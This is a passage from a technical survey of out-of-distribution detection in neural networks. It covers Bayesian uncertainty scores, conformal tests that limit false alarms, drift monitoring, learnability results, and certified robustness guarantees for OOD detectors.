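| 500 digits | 84% / 93% | 47% | 86% |
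| 1,000 digits | 88% / 95% | 73% | 92% |
| 5,000 digits | 97% / 98% | 79% | 96% |
| 5,000 photographs | 86% / 88% | 90% | 91% |

With few training digits, part of the advantage may come from a better classifier. But with 5,000 digits, the two networks are almost equally accurate and the gap in detection is still 16 percentage points. On photographs, the gap nearly disappears. Both photograph networks started from weights trained on a large collection of other images, so neither had to learn its features from 5,000 examples.

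Raina and Schmah approximated the posterior with a Gaussian in which the network's weights are independent, rather than sampling from it. In the digit experiments, they also reduced the term that keeps this Gaussian close to the prior to a tenth of its normal size. Their results support averaging over many networks but provide little evidence about the exact posterior. They attribute the weak performance of mutual information on photographs to the simple Gaussian prior used there, because mutual information did well on digits with a more flexible prior. But the architecture, starting weights and images also differed between the two experiments, so the prior may not be the reason.

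In their tests, scores based on the logits (the class scores before conversion to probabilities) usually worked better than entropy or mutual information. With 5,000 digits, the largest logit, averaged over the sampled networks, detected clothing 98 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for predictive entropy. The choice of score can therefore matter as much as a change of sampler.

A larger comparison, *Ramifications of Approximate Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Mitros, Pakrashi and Mac Namee, 2020), found that Bayesian methods detected unfamiliar inputs better than a plain network across several image collections. Performance fell when the familiar and unfamiliar classes overlapped even slightly. Two of the four methods do not sample weights, and one of those two also trains on examples of unfamiliar data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the posterior.

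D'Angelo and Henning object to the common practice of judging samplers by such benchmarks. A high detection score, like a good predictive score, is not evidence that a sampler is close to the posterior unless we know how well the exact posterior would score. Benchmarks are also limited evidence about the flag itself, because they test only a few chosen datasets out of everything a system might encounter. *SABRE* notes that researchers in this field often assume a detector that does well on a benchmark will do equally well in deployment.

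D'Angelo and Henning also suggest finding inputs on which the model is certain and checking whether they resemble the training data, as they should if low uncertainty indicates familiarity. Their wide ReLU network fails this check on the digits. In planar slices through the space of images, the points where it is most certain barely look like digits.

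## What can be guaranteed about a flag without trusting the sampler

A developer who calls a flag "certified" could mean any of three things, and a proof of one does not establish the others.

| Claim | Means of proof | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The computed score is close to the exact posterior's | A sampling theorem, plus a bound from weights to score | The posterior meets the theorem's conditions |
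| False alarms are rare | A rank test against held-out familiar inputs | New familiar inputs resemble the held-out ones |
| Misses are rare | None that covers every OOD distribution | A restriction on which OOD inputs can occur |

The Langevin theorems apply only to the first claim. The exact Gaussian processes in the previous section had no sampling error but still gave some familiar digits higher scores than unfamiliar ones. The claims about false alarms and misses depend on the inputs, and a developer can study these claims without knowing whether the sampler converged.

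### A limit on false alarms

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe a test that limits false alarms for any score. In their version low scores are suspicious. For an uncertainty score, where high values are suspicious, the steps are:

1. Sample the networks, choose the score $s$, and change neither afterwards.
2. Compute the scores of $n$ familiar inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ that played no part in training or in the choice of score.
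3. Compute the score of the new input $x$ and count the held-out scores that are at least as high.
4. Convert the count into a p-value:

$$p(x) = \frac{1+\#\{i : s(x_i)\ge s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

5. Flag the input if $p(x)\le\alpha$.

With $n = 999$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the test flags an input when at most nine held-out inputs score at least as high. Suppose the new input is familiar and exchangeable with the held-out ones, which means that every ordering of the 1,000 inputs is equally probable. Its score is then equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so the chance that it ranks in the top ten is 1 percent. Ties can only raise $p$, which makes a false alarm less likely.

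This argument does not involve the posterior, so the limit on false alarms does not depend on how good the sampler is. If minibatch noise raises the scores of familiar inputs, it raises the held-out scores too, and the threshold rises with them. Even a random score would satisfy the limit, though it would catch only 1 percent of OOD inputs. A better sampler may catch more of them.

The test needs enough held-out inputs. With 50, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51 (about 0.02), so the test never flags anything at $\alpha = 0.01$. For scores without ties, *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) also gives a lower bound on the false-alarm rate, and with 999 held-out inputs the rate at $\alpha = 0.01$ is exactly 1 percent.

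That figure is an average over all the held-out sets a developer might have drawn. The false-alarm rate for any one set is fixed but unknown, and Bates and colleagues point out that across sets it follows a known distribution. In this example the distribution is Beta(10, 990), so about 7 percent of developers would have a rate above 1.5 percent. Flagging only at $p \le 0.005$ keeps the rate below 1 percent for about 97 percent of held-out sets, but it also misses more out-of-distribution inputs.

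Most flags can be wrong even when the false-alarm rate is low. If one input in 1,000 is OOD and the detector catches all of them, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent produces about ten false flags for every correct one. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false flags in a batch by requiring smaller p-values when few inputs look suspicious. Bates and colleagues prove that it remains valid even though the p-values depend on the same held-out set. But with 999 held-out inputs, a batch of 1,000 test inputs and a 10 percent limit on the expected share of false flags, the procedure flags either nothing or at least ten inputs, so it would usually miss a lone OOD input.

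### When familiar inputs change

Exchangeability fails if the familiar inputs change after calibration, as they can with a new camera or a different group of patients. If their distribution moves from $P$ to $Q$, the false-alarm rate can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the two, so a distance of 0.05 could turn a rate of 1 percent into 6 percent. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses this bound for prediction sets and adds that estimating the distance is impractical without the densities.

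*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows that only changes in the distribution of the scores can reduce coverage, so a change in the inputs that doesn't affect their scores is harmless. Giving recent calibration data more weight reduces the loss of coverage from gradual drift. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the intended 90 percent for a long stretch, while the coverage of the weighted version stayed close to it.

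Drift can affect a flag just as strongly. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) reports tests of detectors calibrated on training data in 96 settings with images, text and documents. The detectors had a nominal false-alarm rate of 10 percent but flagged an average of 19.4 percent of familiar test inputs.

A developer can monitor the stream for such changes. In *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021), the method ranks each observation among all those so far, breaking ties at random. If the stream is exchangeable, the resulting p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets against this. A bet on small p-values multiplies the capital by

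$$1-(p-\tfrac12)$$

at each observation. The average of this factor over uniform p-values is 1, so the gambler expects no gain from an exchangeable stream. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches $c$ is at most $1/c$. An alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1 percent chance of ever being false. Twelve p-values of 0.01 in a row would be enough to trigger it, since $1.49^{12}\approx120$.

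Vovk and colleagues tested the method on wine data by switching from white wines to red ones. When they ranked each wine by its distance from the nearest training example, which requires no labels, the alarm came after a median of 29 red wines. When they ranked wines by prediction error, the medians ranged from 55 to 720. The gambler must see only the p-values because, as *Betting on Moments* (2026) notes, a valid bet based on the full data could never gain anything.

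An alarm does not reveal whether familiar inputs have drifted or OOD inputs have arrived. Balachandran proves that unlabelled data cannot always settle this, and that the ambiguity limits detection. Suppose 5 percent of the stream is OOD and looks exactly like the most extreme 10 percent of familiar inputs. That extreme region then contains

$$0.05 + 0.95\times0.10 = 14.5\%$$

of the stream. The same stream could arise from drift alone, with no OOD inputs at all. A detector that keeps false alarms to 10 percent in that case can flag at most 10/14.5, or 69 percent, of the region, and so it catches at most 69 percent of the OOD inputs when they are present. Balachandran also gives a method for recalibrating on the unlabelled stream. It kept false alarms to 4.2 percent on average in the settings with drift, and its median detection rate was 67 percent of what a threshold set with knowledge of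 the labels achieved.

### Why misses have no general limit

A detector with a 1 percent false-alarm rate gives low scores to 99 percent of familiar inputs and leaves them unflagged. If an OOD distribution produces only low-scoring inputs, the detector misses all of them.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove a related result for any score that can take the same value on different inputs. They construct an OOD distribution that produces each score as often as the familiar distribution does, but uses only some of the inputs with that score. A detector that uses the score flags these inputs as often as familiar ones, so it does no better than guessing. An uncertainty score reduces each input to one number, so the result applies to it even when the posterior is exact.

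These OOD distributions may consist entirely of familiar inputs in unusual proportions, and few developers would want to flag such inputs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a guarantee must specify the relevant OOD distributions. If those distributions share inputs with the familiar distribution, every test will make some errors, and a detector based on a wrong model of the familiar data can outperform one based on the true distribution.

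One natural restriction is that the two distributions never produce the same input. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask whether this is enough to make detection learnable, meaning that an algorithm trained only on familiar data approaches the lowest achievable error as the data grow, for every permitted pair of distributions. Without any restriction, detection is not learnable by any class of detectors that offers a real choice between flagging and accepting.

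Even when the distributions don't overlap, the problem remains for detectors of limited flexibility (finite VC dimension, which ordinary networks have) if, for any given input, the class contains a detector that flags it, and there is no limit on how many inputs a detector may accept. Fang and colleagues prove that fully connected networks can learn detection for such distributions only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images of the size used in CIFAR-10. Without further assumptions, an image absent from the training data could belong to either distribution, so learnability as the training data grow without limit offers little assurance for a training set of realistic size.

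*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) removes the limit on flexibility and lets the required amount of data depend on the distributions. Separation is still not enough, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The table shows which further assumptions help.

| Assumption, in addition to separation | Learnable if the data needed may vary | Learnable with one sample size for all cases |
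|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| A gap of more than $\tau$ between the distributions | yes | if familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| A density (familiar or OOD) that varies at a controlled rate | yes | if familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| Familiar inputs fill a convex region | no, in two or more dimensions | no |
| A convex region, and familiar inputs have a density | yes | no |

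If every OOD input is more than $\tau$ from every familiar one, then flagging all inputs farther than $\tau$ from every training example catches every OOD input, because the training examples are themselves familiar. The rule raises a false alarm when a familiar input is farther than $\tau$ from every training example, and preventing this takes a very large number of examples in high dimensions. Suppose the familiar inputs fill a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and $\tau = 0.5$. Dividing the cube into equal smaller cubes with diagonals shorter than $\tau$ takes $7^{10}$, or about 280 million, of them. A training example in each would rule out false alarms.

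The rule uses no posterior, but the developer has to know $\tau$ and cannot find it from familiar data alone. Pixel distance may not provide such a gap, since some clothing pictures in the previous section were closer to the training digits than some test digits were.

### A limit on misses for a known class

If examples of the OOD inputs are available, a developer can reverse the rank test to limit misses. If the developer has 999 examples of one OOD class and flags every input that scores at least as high as the tenth-lowest of them, the detector misses 1 percent of new examples of that class on average, provided that they are exchangeable with the first 999. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) uses conformal methods in this way to limit the misses of a camera-based fire alarm. The guarantee covers only the class that supplied the examples, and it does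 not limit the false-alarm rate, because one threshold cannot fix both error rates in advance.

### Inputs far from the training data

Some theorems describe OOD inputs geometrically, such as by their distance from the training data, instead of by examples. The first result of this kind for ReLU networks was negative. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\delta$. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear, up to a constant, within each. The scaled input eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between the class scores normally grow in proportion to $\delta$. For almost every starting input, a single network's confidence then approaches 100 percent.

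Averaging over weights can prevent this. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, give the weights of a two-class network a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. If only the last layer is uncertain, both the mean and the standard deviation of the log-odds grow in proportion to $\delta$, so their ratio settles down. Using a standard approximation for the averaged prediction, they show that the confidence far away is at most

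$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{(\pi/8)\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right),$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest variance in any direction. They prove a similar bound for uncertainty in all layers, using a linear approximation of the network. The Gaussian need not be the true posterior, so the bound does not require an accurate sampler.

Whether the bound guarantees a flag depends on the ratio $r = \|\mu\|/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}$. For $r = 1$, the bound limits confidence to 83 percent, so predictive entropy is at least 0.65 bits. For $r = 3$, the limit is 99.2 percent, and entropy can be as low as 0.07 bits. These limits are slightly too low because they use an approximation. For an uncertain last layer, the exact limit is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $r$, which is 84 percent for $r = 1$ and 99.9 percent for $r = 3$. With an entropy threshold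 of 0.5 bits, a flag far from the training data is therefore guaranteed only if $r$ is below about 1.2. More training data usually shrinks the smallest variance, which weakens the guarantee.

A follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), adds infinitely many ReLU features through a Gaussian process. The output's variance then grows with the cube of the distance instead of the square, while its mean still grows linearly. The prediction therefore approaches 50/50 far from the data, whatever the value of $r$.

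A guarantee of this kind doesn't require Bayesian weights. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class that dominates the original ones far from the data. Hein and colleagues prove that the predictions of a network built from radial basis functions become nearly uniform there, and they give an explicit distance beyond which this holds. The results about limits have little bearing on ordinary photographs, because pixel values have a fixed range, so an image can't be arbitrarily far from the training set.

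### Certified detection within a perturbation ball

Other guarantees cover every small change to a particular OOD image. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) presents GOOD, a training method for networks whose confidence stays provably low when an attacker changes each pixel by up to a fixed amount. The proof uses interval arithmetic. If two pixels can each change by up to 0.01, a unit that computes $x_1 - 2x_2$ can change by at most 0.03. Computing such intervals layer by layer gives an upper limit on the final confidence.

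The same calculation could certify an average over sampled networks, because the confidence of the average never exceeds the average of the upper limits on each network's confidence. This would hold for any sampler, but the intervals may be too wide to be useful unless training keeps them narrow.

Later methods made such certificates easier to combine with ordinary classifiers. ProoD, from *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), joins a classifier to a separate certified detector with almost no loss of accuracy. DISTRO, from *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023), adds noise to the image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, so it can certify any classifier without special training. Its guarantee covers changes to the image that are limited in total size instead of at each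 pixel.

These certificates do not show that the next OOD image will have low confidence in the first place. Researchers measure the share of test images that receive a useful certificate, which depends on the image collection. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) also reports that certified detectors performed worse than adversarially trained ones against changes of 8/255 per pixel, a common test size.

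Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, score noisy copies of an image and use both the median score and how much the scores vary, since they vary more for OOD images. Under attack, their detector ranked an OOD image as more suspicious than a familiar one up to 40 percentage points more often than earlier detectors did. This result was measured against particular attacks, so it does not certify the detector against others.

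*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) derives certificates for single inputs from the structure of the familiar data. If the features of all familiar inputs lie in a known subspace, an input whose features leave that subspace must be OOD. An OOD input whose features stay inside the subspace receives no flag, so the absence of a flag does not show that an input is familiar.
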